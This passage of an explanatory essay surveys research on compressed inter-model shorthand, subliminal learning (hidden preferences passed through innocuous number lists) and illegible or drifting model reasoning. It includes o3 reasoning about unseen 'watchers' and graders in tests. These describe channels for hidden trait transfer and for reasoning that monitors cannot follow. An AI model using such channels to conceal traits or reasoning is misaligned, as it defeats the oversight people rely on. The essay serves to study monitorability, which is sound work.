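| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 83 | 83 | 93 | 91 | 76 | 71 |
| Claude | 95 | 85 | 84 | 94 | 94 | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen | 94 | 78 | 84 | 93 | 87 | 74 | 70 |
| Kimi | 93 | 80 | 79 | 89 | 90 | 72 | 69 |
| Average | 95 | 82 | 84 | 92 | 91 | 78 | 72 |

Average scores depend more on which model wrote the text (72% to 92%) than on which model read it (80% to 88%). Models also have no advantage in reading their own text, where they score 0.3 points lower than their averages as writers and readers would predict. Kimi did worse on its own text than any other reader did. It should have been able to read any private code of its own, so its versions had probably lost or garbled details.

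GPT-5.4's text may have worked best partly because it was longer. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini more than 95%, with the others between 80% and 90%. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because readers did better with Gemini's text than with Kimi's, although Gemini cut more. The scores may also include some lucky guesses, since random guessing would give 25%. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well models did with the questions alone.

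Reading the shorthand can take more reasoning. DeepSeek wrote an average of 473 tokens of reasoning per question with the original passages, 628 with Claude's versions and 2,493 with Kimi's. Larger models were not consistently better at reading it. Among five Qwen models reading Gemini's text, accuracy fell by 10.8 to 15.0 points, and it fell more for a model with 397 billion parameters than for one with 27 billion.

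The shorthand also worked in conversations between agents. When two copies of Gemini compressed their messages during a research task, they used 39% fewer tokens and kept 96.6% of their original score. Gemini and GPT-5.4 together used 44% fewer tokens and kept 99.7%, so pairing different models did not make communication harder.

### Why the readers need no codebook

Agents that invent a code need practice to agree on what each signal means. BabelTele's readers had no practice with the writer, but readers and writer had all learned from large amounts of similar text. That text contains the Chinese word for commercial housing, the legal abbreviation "K" and the arrow for "therefore", so the writer only has to choose among conventions that the reader knows.

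A shorthand text *z* works if the reader gives the original content *x* a high probability, P_reader(*x* | *z*). The writer only has access to its own probabilities, P_writer(*x* | *z*). If the two models learned from similar text, these probabilities will often be close, and when they are, shorthand that is clear to the writer will also be clear to the reader. New symbols can work too if the text introduces them, as it does with the house emoji.

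Zhu and colleagues suggest that other models can read the shorthand because their training overlaps with that of the model that wrote it, but do not test this directly. One test would be to replace the familiar symbols with arbitrary ones. If the explanation is right, other models should then be unable to understand the text unless it also defines the new symbols.

### Formats that models choose for themselves

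Models could already use milder alternatives to ordinary prose in 2024. *Beyond Natural Language* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoForm, a method that added an instruction encouraging models to choose another format. For reasoning, the models often chose lists, logical expressions or tables.

In one experiment, two agents each had part of the information needed to answer a question and had to talk to each other. On one set of questions, when GPT-4 started the conversation with GPT-3.5, AutoForm reduced the average length by 72.7%, from 345.5 tokens to 94.3, and the answers matched the reference answers slightly better. In five other tests where GPT-4 started, AutoForm shortened the conversations by between 9% and 41%, with answers at least as good. When GPT-3.5 started, the answers were about as good as in ordinary language or slightly worse.

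The messages resembled KQML, a language that computer scientists designed for software agents in the 1990s. They often had an "@" before the recipient's name, a short label such as "ContextCheck" for the purpose, and then the content. When Chen and colleagues told two GPT-4 agents to use KQML itself, the agents did equally well on one set of questions but used 314 tokens, compared with 115 in the format they chose themselves.

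The team also had one model choose a format for a task and another use it. GPT-3.5 averaged 49.7% on five reasoning tasks with formats chosen by GPT-4, and 49.9% with its own. These averages are close only because GPT-4's format helped GPT-3.5 a great deal on a coin-flip task. On the other four tasks, the average fell from 46.7% to 41.4%. Gemini Pro showed the same pattern. GPT-4 did nearly as well with GPT-3.5's formats as with its own (71.7% against 73.1%), so formats may transfer better to a stronger model than to a weaker one.

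People can read most AutoForm messages, so they are only indirect evidence about unreadable text. *When LLMs Develop Languages* goes further by having several agents invent compact symbolic languages for reasoning, without regard for human readers. The system keeps the languages that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. Models can also drift into shorthand during training without being asked to.

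### Number lists that pass on a preference

Alex Cloud and colleagues described a much narrower channel in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the usual procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves some animal, such as owls.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of short number sequences.
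3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls, to produce those replies.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The lists look unremarkable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives examples from an owl-loving teacher. One reply repeats the numbers from the question and adds "43, 19, 582, 291, 857", and another only rearranges the numbers in the question. Training on such lists can still have a large effect. One of Feng and colleagues' students named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher.

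Students that train on numbers from a model without the preference do not acquire it, so number lists in general do not cause it. Cloud and colleagues also tried to identify the animal from the lists, including by using other language models as judges, but none of their methods worked. Even a copy of the student could not name the animal after reading hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt. The preference appeared only when training on the examples changed the student's weights.

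The order of the numbers often matters too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's replies sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling did not change how often each number appeared, so frequencies alone could not explain the effect in these models.

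Tang and colleagues got a different result with Pythia-160M, a small model without chat training. They replaced every number in the replies with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in four small OLMo models. So in some models, much of the signal is a slight change in how often each number appears.

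### Why training on unrelated text can work

Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training gives the teacher its preference by changing the weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs for a number prompt then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how much each output changes when each weight does. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

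η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The product of the teacher's change and the student's change shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · (η Jᵀ J Δ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. If the preference affects the teacher's outputs at all, the student moves at least partly in the same direction, whatever the prompts are about.

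A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its liking for owls is a, and its number output is a + 2b. The teacher's training raises a by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. The student is trained only on the number output. Gradient steps change b twice as fast as a, so the student matches the teacher after raising a by 0.02 and b by 0.04, and gains a fifth of the teacher's extra liking for owls. A student with a different internal structure, whose number output is −a + 2b, would match the same increase by lowering a by 0.02 and raising b by 0.04, and would like owls less.

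*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this proof guarantees only the first step. The teacher may also be too far from the starting point for the approximation to hold. Most of the experiments create the preference with an instruction, which does not change the teacher's weights, so the argument applies to them only if some small change in the weights would affect the outputs in much the same way as the instruction does.

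In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the explanation over many training steps on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the ten outputs. The student then learned to copy only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using only images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

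The student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition about 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed only that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the explanation in a small network, but the student could copy exact output values. That is a much richer signal than number lists provide, because a student that trains on text gets only the tokens the teacher picked.

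### Numbers that go with owls

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggest how a preference for owls could change which numbers a model picks. A model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its vectors, so the output vectors of different tokens have to overlap. Raising the probability of "owl" can therefore also raise the probability of an unrelated token such as "087". The paper calls such tokens entangled.

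Suppose the score for "owl" rises by 3 and the overlap passes on a fifth of this to "087". The score for "087" then rises by 0.6, which makes it about 1.8 (e^0.6) times as likely. If its probability was one in a thousand, it would now appear about 55 times in 30,000 numbers instead of 30. Nobody would notice this in a single list, but a student that trains on all of them could learn it. Raising the student's score for "087" would then raise its score for "owl" through the same overlap.

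The best evidence for this comes from prompts. When Zur and colleagues told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it preferred cats rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in other animals' lists.

But entanglement seems to be only part of the explanation. If it works through rare tokens, excluding them should stop the transfer, but when Zur and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 nano, the success rate for owls only fell from 60% to about 28%. Later work by Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Hadley and Gultepe, found that the preference can transfer without rare tokens or overlapping output vectors. They traced most of the signal to a small fraction of positions in the lists, where teachers with different preferences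 would pick different numbers. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also finds that entanglement contributes to the transfer through number lists but is not the main cause.

The term "entanglement" is ambiguous. According to *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026), it can mean that an animal and a number become more likely together, that their output vectors are similar, that the animal can be read from the model's activations, or that those activations control the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Measurements of entanglement also depend on whether the tokeniser treats a number such as 087 as one token or several.

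### Which students pick up the preference

The effect is real but depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can have. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change.

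Feng and colleagues found that this pattern came from the choice of learning rate. When they chose the best rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank increased. A student trained with all its weights free to change chose the cat only 3% of the time, but this kind of training could also pass on the preference when there were far more lists. Tang and colleagues also observed this in Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not essential. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions on the student favour simple changes, such as a general liking for cats, over many small adjustments that fit individual lists.

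Nief and colleagues found a separate limit related to context. They trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and included Qwen's standard opening instruction in every example. When the test included the same instruction, up to 50% of answers mentioned wolves. Without it, about 13% did, close to the original 9%.

Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got preference rates of almost 100% in its eight-billion-parameter version. A failure to find the effect in one model may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the model.

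Cloud and colleagues found that number lists did not pass the preference from one model to another when the two started from different weights. Tang and colleagues tested this more closely with pairs of small models, and varied what the two models had in common. They counted the students that ended up giving the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students only.

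| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same finished model | 86% | 9.6 points |
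| OLMo: same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurs even between different kinds of model, but it is usually much weaker. Shared starting weights made a clear difference in Pythia but almost none in OLMo, unless the rest of the training was also the same. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

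Preferences pass between different models more easily when the student learns from more than numbers. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These probabilities include those of animal words, even if no animal appears in the text. When the researchers left out the probabilities of animal words, the effect shrank sharply, and it almost vanished in a test with a smaller Pythia model as the teacher and a larger one as the student.

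In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the teacher's favourite subject. The preference can still reach unrelated models. But Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the subject by reading the answers. The filter had missed traces of it in the wording, and any model that can read the language could learn from them.

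### Why the numbers are not a message

Number lists pass on a preference without containing a statement that a reader could decode. BabelTele works as soon as another model reads it, but these lists have almost no effect in a prompt and work only by changing the student's weights. The link between the numbers and the animal depends on details of the model that wrote them, so it can be different in another model. In the two-weight example, the second student's preference for owls weakened.

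Hadley and Gultepe tested whether these links reflect meaningful associations, such as cats leading to more nines because they are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the altered model as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the effect if the links were meaningful, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental features of the weights carry much of the signal, although the team tried only one version of the experiment and does not consider it conclusive.

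Someone who has the model can recover part of the information. Zur and colleagues could often match a set of lists to its animal by counting the entangled numbers, but they needed the model to identify those numbers. After training, more can be recovered from the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) developed the weight lens, a method that identified nearly every student's preference from its weights alone. They also used a student to interpret captions for an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often than before, although the student had trained only on numbers.

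## Invented notation in the written reasoning of language models

Zhu and colleagues asked models to write the dense shorthand they called BabelTele, but models can also start to write in a dense notation without being asked, during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reprints part of the model's reasoning about a card puzzle from near the end of its training. Hyphens replace most spaces, playing cards are mixed with arrows and skulls, and the excerpt breaks off after "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

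### Decoding the card puzzle

Anthropic does not name the game, but the notation fits FreeCell, a form of solitaire, or a close variant of it. The cards lie face up in columns. A card can move onto another that is one rank higher and of the opposite colour, such as the nine of hearts onto the ten of spades. The player can also put one card in each of a few spare spaces, called cells, and gets stuck when a card must go in a cell and none is free. In the excerpt below, the model works out which cards would occupy the cells as it removes cards from one column after another.

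| Notation | Reading |
|---|---|
| {6♠}+2 | The six of spades is in a cell, and two cells are free |
| {6♠ 9♥}+1 | The nine of hearts is in a cell too, and one is free |
| {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | The four of clubs takes the last cell |
| 9♦8♠→10♣-✓-no-cell | The nine of diamonds, with the eight of spades on it, can go onto the ten of clubs without taking up a cell |
| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The eight of hearts needs a cell, but none is free |
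| 💀💀 | Dead end |

The arithmetic is consistent. One card leaves two cells free, two cards leave one, and three leave none, so this puzzle has three cells instead of FreeCell's usual four. The excerpt also names six moves of one card onto another, and all six follow the rules for rank and colour. If the model had picked the target cards at random, each would have had about a 4% chance of being right (2 of the other 51 cards).

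Someone who can read the notation can also look for mistakes in it. In FreeCell, a player with no empty column can move only one more card at a time than there are empty cells. The model applies this rule elsewhere in the excerpt, where it writes that three full cells limit a "chunk", apparently a run of cards, to one card. But in the stretch above, it ticks off a two-card move while the cells are full. The move looks illegal unless another column was empty at that point. Anthropic does not print the deal, so readers cannot check whether one was, or whether the model had the cards' positions right.

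A fixed glossary does not quite work for the arrows. A single arrow (→) is a move, and a right double arrow (⟹) means "so" or "leads to". A left double arrow (⟸) usually means "requires", so "5♦-freed-⟸-J♥→Q♠" means that freeing the five of diamonds requires moving the jack of hearts onto the queen of spades. In one chain, though, the model writes "K♣-seat-⟸-chunk", where the arrow must mean "is needed for", because the chunk goes onto the king of clubs after the king is in place. Of the 13 left double arrows, eight mean "requires" and five, all in that one chain, mean "is needed for". Perhaps "because of" covers both meanings, but a reader still has to work out from the game which event comes first.

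Some of the vocabulary is easy to guess from its use. A "seat" is a place where a card can go, a card "drains" when it leaves its cell, and its "window" is the time it spends there. Other expressions, such as "at crack", remain unclear.

The skulls seem to stand for a number in only one of the eight cases. The first time they appear, four cards need cells at the same time, and the model writes "FOUR" followed by four skulls.

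| Skulls | What the model has just worked out |
|---|---|
| 4 | Four cards need cells at the same time |
| 1 | Two of those cards cannot avoid being in cells together |
| 2 | 6♠, J♦ and 9♥ fill the cells |
| 1 | The chunk has to move after 9♥ has gone into a cell |
| 3 | With 6♠, J♦ and 9♥ in the cells, only one card can move at a time |
| 2 | 8♥ needs a cell, but 6♠, 9♥ and 4♣ fill them |
| 1 | 8♥ has no other place to go |
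| 3 | J♦ needs a cell, but 6♠, 9♥ and 8♥ fill them |

The same three cards get two skulls the first time and three the second. Including the card that is waiting for a cell does not explain the number of skulls either, because the sixth and eighth rows would then both have four cards, but they have two and three skulls. A looser pattern is that single skulls follow a word such as "FORCED" or "NONE" and longer runs follow a shortage of cells. This could easily be chance, since there are only eight cases and nobody predicted the pattern. The skulls mark dead ends, and their number probably adds emphasis at most.

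A simpler case of repetition that does not count anything appears in GPT-5's reasoning, which contained many rows of dots in transcripts from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A commenter under 1a3orn's typology of strange reasoning noticed that nearly every row had exactly 16 dots. Because the number hardly varies, it cannot be a record of a changing quantity, though METR had cut some of the dots before publication. Sixteen dots may simply be one token.

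### How often such text occurs

Anthropic used two earlier Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5, and researchers then read the summaries and related transcripts. They found illegible reasoning in a few training environments (types of task, each rewarded in its own way) when the model worked for a long time. The card puzzle was the worst. In most of the long attempts near the end of training, the model's reasoning started in language that people could follow and gradually became incomprehensible.

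These were training tasks, and Anthropic gives no rate for the model's work in general. In the card's key findings, Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than earlier models', with a lot of jargon and a telegraphic style. Almost completely illegible passages do occur, but rarely.

The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person, so it could still write English. A garbled command to a tool will usually fail, and a person can complain about a garbled reply, but garbled reasoning has no comparable consequence if the answer is right. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a blog post that reprints the excerpt, takes this switch as one reason to call the notation more a form of compression than a language. Much of the notation comes from existing conventions. Logicians use the double arrows, mathematicians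 use braces for sets, and the model's "verdammt" is German for "damn".

Two later system cards report more text of this kind. For Claude Sonnet 5, released at the end of June 2026, Anthropic notes some increase in "illegible thinking", which it defines as reasoning that is unlike human writing and difficult to follow. Another model scored about 2,900 test sessions for it. The printed example, from a problem about covering a grid with tiles, is much easier to read than the card puzzle because it is mostly English in capitals without spaces, such as "TILESMUSTBECONTIGUOUSINTHEFULLGRID".

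Anthropic also found more cases with middling scores, which appear to have a different cause. In these cases, the model wrote an invalid control sequence, did not recognise the mistake, and then hallucinated without any further useful reasoning. A higher illegibility score can therefore reflect more breakdowns as well as more compression.

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports more illegible thinking than in Opus 4.8. Some Anthropic staff had also noticed occasional "glitchy" sequences, in which the model often switched languages temporarily. Over the same sessions, the model used as a judge found fewer cases of "unfaithful thinking", meaning reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only Opus 5's replies. This is only partly reassuring, because a judge that cannot follow a passage may also miss what is surprising about it.

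### Ordinary words with new meanings

The notation in the card puzzle is visibly odd, but a model can also keep a normal-looking word and change what it refers to, as agents did with "tree" and "punk" when they trained together. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported this in o3, in a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog about metagaming, their term for a model reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it when nothing in the task's story mentions this. Their test scenarios came from earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

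Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be monitoring or scoring the model from outside the story. Someone skimming such a passage would probably notice nothing unusual, and the researchers had to do extensive manual reading to find these words.

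The higher frequency alone would be weak evidence of new meanings, because metagaming also became more common during this training, and a model that thinks more about graders will use words for them more often. The growing share of uses that refer to something outside the story is better evidence. Still, some of the shifts in meaning are small. "Watchers" is an ordinary English word for people who might be watching, and a commenter under 1a3orn's post finds it a natural word for anyone who suspects that their thoughts are being read. The new use of "scoreboard" is a short metaphorical step from its ordinary meaning.

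Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised a test but attributed it to Redwood when somebody else had written it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model may not have been mistaken, since it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". If they are right, a reader who takes the name literally will see a false claim about who wrote the test where the model only noted that it was being tested.

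Schoen and Nitishinskaya distinguish these words from others, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", that o3 repeats when its reasoning degenerates. Those are easy to spot because people hardly ever use them in such contexts. According to figures that 1a3orn quotes, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do when answering science questions, and 6,943 times as often in alignment tests. The ratios are so large partly because people rarely write about marinades, but they show that o3 used the word habitually.

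### Foreign words in English reasoning

Models also switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, includes Apollo Research's measurements of how many reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts | About one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% | 8,300 |

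The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times that of GPT-5. Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English words. They were also more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops, so the measurement counts both sensible substitution and breakdown. It does not count words from other languages written in Latin letters, such as "verdammt".

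DeepSeek's V3.2 model similarly may write 至少 in the middle of English reasoning. This is Chinese for "at least" and fits the sentence, so a reader who knows both languages can follow it. The two expressions may be almost interchangeable for the model, and the final answer does not depend on which one it uses. DeepSeek rewarded V3.2 for staying in one language, which reduces such switches but evidently does not eliminate them.

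A misspelling gives some idea of where the Chinese comes from. One model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by its sound can easily select the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from text that people had typed in a hurry.

### Compression under a length penalty

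The cause on 1a3orn's list that has attracted the most attention is the development of a more efficient language. If a model happens to use a word in a slightly unusual sense in a successful attempt, training makes that use more likely. Later attempts can rely on it, and the meanings of other words can then shift in relation to it. After enough rounds, the model would have a language that is efficient for its tasks but unreadable to people. 1a3orn expects word frequencies in such a language to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare, as in human languages. This is a weak test, because random typing that includes spaces produces a similar pattern.

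A more direct reason for compression is that developers often penalise long reasoning, which costs money. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested how such a penalty affects grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Two phrasings of each event counted as correct, and one was usually shorter by a known number of tokens, for example because it omitted an optional "that". People use both phrasings and choose between them by context.

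The researchers varied two settings. One was the length penalty, λ. The other, β, was a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the original model, which held the model close to its old way of writing. In theory, the best compromise between reward and closeness changes the odds of the short version in a simple way. If it saves *d* tokens and each token costs λ, then

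new odds = old odds × e^(λd/β)

Suppose the original model writes each version half the time, the short one saves one token, and β is 0.04. A length penalty λ of 0.04 multiplies the odds of the short version by e, so the model writes it 73% of the time. With a λ of 0.12, it does so 95% of the time. As β approaches zero, even a tiny length penalty pushes the share towards 100%. If λ and β are both zero, both versions earn the same reward and the formula is undefined.

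The results follow this outline. With β at 0.04, the preference for short versions rose gradually as the length penalty increased. With β at zero, every nonzero length penalty made the model omit an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the patterns it had trained on. With β and the length penalty both at zero, the omission rate in the three training runs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random starting conditions. This last result is a clear example of drift, because each run acquired its own habit even though the reward favoured neither version.

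The shortening carried over to other phrases with an optional "that", such as "sure (that)", but not to most unrelated patterns. Of the four unrelated patterns Clark and colleagues tried, only the choice between two forms of the possessive showed an effect, and only when β was zero. The experiment used one small model and single sentences, and a sentence without "that" is still good English. It shows that a length penalty can change grammar without any instruction to be brief, but the experiment is very different from the card puzzle.

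Clark and colleagues also examined the conversations, code sessions and essays of nine current models. Compared with human writing, all nine used more rare word combinations and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally need a living one. Many also make verbs out of nouns, as in "calendar it". The team then compared texts from the Olmo family of open models with versions it had translated into Japanese and back. In this comparison, rare word pairs became more common from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model, which fits the idea that later stages of training make the language denser. However, these texts were written for people and may have changed for different reasons than the private reasoning did.

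Not all shorthand saves tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2 was trained with a length penalty, and its reasoning becomes terser over a long problem. In a puzzle about the order of events with animal names, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full name is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full names. A language that had evolved to reduce the token count would not contain such abbreviations, but a model that imitates the look of human notes, in which "Dg" does save a pen stroke, might well write them.

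The same doubt applies to parts of the Mythos 5 excerpt. "J♥→Q♠-⟸-J♦-cell-✗-FULL" is shorter than the English sentence it replaces, but its hyphens may use more tokens than spaces would. Many tokenisers combine a space with the next word in a single token, while a hyphen often takes a token of its own. Writing three skulls instead of one doesn't save tokens either. Anthropic does not say whether the card puzzle had a length penalty.

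### By-products, fresh starts, drift and conflicting habits

Odd text can also become more common without being useful. As with Facebook's negotiation bots, a token's credit usually depends on how the whole attempt's reward compares with the average. If a model succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem and each success has a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Every token in a successful attempt then gets a credit of 0.75, and every token in a failed one gets −0.25. If the model repeats a word in one success and one failure, the repetition gets a total of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and becomes more likely, although it had no effect on either result.

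Over many problems, training should reinforce a harmless habit that has no connection to success about as much as it discourages it. To spread, the habit needs either luck or some connection to success, for example if repetition tends to follow the long, careful reasoning that solves hard problems. Once the habit has spread, training does little to remove it. If the repetition occurs in all eight attempts, the two successes contribute 2 × 0.75 and the six failures contribute −6 × 0.25, for a total of zero. This would explain how a useless habit can persist in a model that otherwise keeps improving.

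Meta observed something similar with CWM, a model for programming tasks. In a passage that Schoen quotes under 1a3orn's post, the company reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in training, but can increase again later when some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. Another commenter, Jozdien, suspects that odd words are not part of the reasoning but have become slightly useful anyway, perhaps because they give the model more steps of computation. If so, deleting them would do some harm, and experiments can test whether it does.

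1a3orn proposes a third possibility, a "context refresh". Earlier text influences each new token, so a model that has filled pages with a failing approach tends to continue it. The model has no single token that means "ignore all that". A burst of unrelated words might weaken the old text's influence enough for the model to try a new approach, and if that approach succeeds, training rewards the burst too. In 1a3orn's example, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returned to the question.

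The Mythos 5 excerpt is similar on a smaller scale. The model writes "F-F-F-F-F", "THE-NEW-CANCER" and "verdammt" at three different dead ends, and each time it immediately follows with a new plan. This may only be because frustration and new plans both follow dead ends, as they do in human writing. Another difficulty is that attention can reach earlier text at any distance, so the failed approach stays in view after a few dozen words of nonsense. The nonsense would have to work by changing what the model attends to. 1a3orn expects such text to come in large blocks, and to be rarer in models that can use tools, because a tool's output already interrupts the old pattern.

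A model's writing can drift even if the changes bring no benefit. If many ways of writing earn the same reward, small random changes accumulate, much as speech on an isolated island changes over centuries. The runs without penalties in the study by Clark and colleagues behaved this way. 1a3orn points out that if drift were the whole explanation, forcing a model to write normally would not hurt its performance. But DeepSeek reported that its R1 model did slightly worse when it was rewarded for staying in one language. This is modest evidence that mixing languages had some use, though adding any second reward may make training on the first somewhat less effective.

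Odd text might also come from two habits that work well separately but interfere with each other. 1a3orn compares this with a distracted person who puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. A model has to express everything in one stream of tokens, so if the two habits favour different continuations, the result may belong to neither. This should happen mostly on unfamiliar questions, especially those that combine topics, and practice should reduce it. The card puzzle does not fit this explanation, since Mythos 5 wrote its strangest text there near the end of training, after much practice.

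The model o3 used "marinade" at least as heavily on routine science questions as in alignment tests, where it would have had more reason to hide something. This counts against the explanation that it used the word to conceal its reasoning from people, although models might in principle write obscurely for that purpose.

Since 1a3orn expects these causes to mix, the main one may change in the course of a single training run.

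### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning leads to such language unless developers prevent it, or whether particular training choices cause it. The dispute is about small changes, such as words gradually acquiring new meanings, since few on either side expect a complete new language. Even these small changes could make the reasoning hard for people to monitor.

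Those who regard drift as the default point to models that trained with little pressure to stay readable. The meanings of o3's words shifted during training that aimed only at capabilities. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which trained on reward without first imitating readable reasoning, mixed languages and was often hard to follow. DeepSeek then gave R1 readable examples to imitate and added the language reward, which suggests the problem had not gone away on its own. Meta's experience with CWM provides evidence from a third developer. Agents that train together on reward alone also drift, as happened in the translation and picture games.

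The other side replies that most reasoning models, including those from Google, xAI, Alibaba and Moonshot, write something close to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning strongly pushed models in general towards strange language, their reasoning should be at least as strange as o3's. On this view, a model's style depends mainly on the text it imitates before reinforcement learning begins, and o3 had an unlucky start or a faulty training set-up. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use some of o3's odd words, but they are not independent evidence against this view, because OpenAI may have trained them on reasoning that o3 wrote.

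Readable reasoning is weak evidence that drift is rare, however, if developers trained it to be readable. Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded the reasoning text of its models until the Claude 4.5 generation. Later models did not receive that training, but they first learned to imitate reasoning from earlier models that did. Anthropic also accidentally showed reasoning text to the systems that assign rewards during part of the training of several recent models. Outsiders don't know whether most other developers did anything similar, so those developers' models could have readable reasoning either because drift is rare or because the developers corrected it.

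This uncertainty affects both sides. No observation could contradict a theory that explains every readable model by a hidden correction and every unreadable one by drift. Direct training on reasoning text also does not always make it easier to read. The safety training that apparently introduced o3's repetitive loops included examples of reasoning to imitate. This surprised even researchers who had studied o3's reasoning closely.

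DeepSeek's token-wasting abbreviations and the Chinese misspelling support the view that much odd text is imitation of informal human writing. Imitation does not explain the use of "Redwood" as a general word for safety tests, since people do not use the name that way. The examples also do not show how a model comes to rely on one kind of human writing more than another. Reward could make a model imitate hurried notes instead of finished prose, which would make its reasoning harder to read even if it invented no new conventions.

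Mythos 5 does not fit either position well. Claude models had a reputation for readable reasoning, and this one began its card puzzles in readable language, so a readable start did not prevent the change. But the change was severe in only a few environments, and it should have been more widespread if rewarding correct answers were enough to produce it everywhere. The length of the attempts probably matters. The puzzle itself may matter too, because the model has to keep track of dozens of cards and a suit symbol is more convenient than a name.

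A comparison of two later Claude models also suggests that developers have some control over readability. Clark and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 used fewer hard-to-read constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, though the difference was clear in only eight. They examined the models' replies, not their reasoning.

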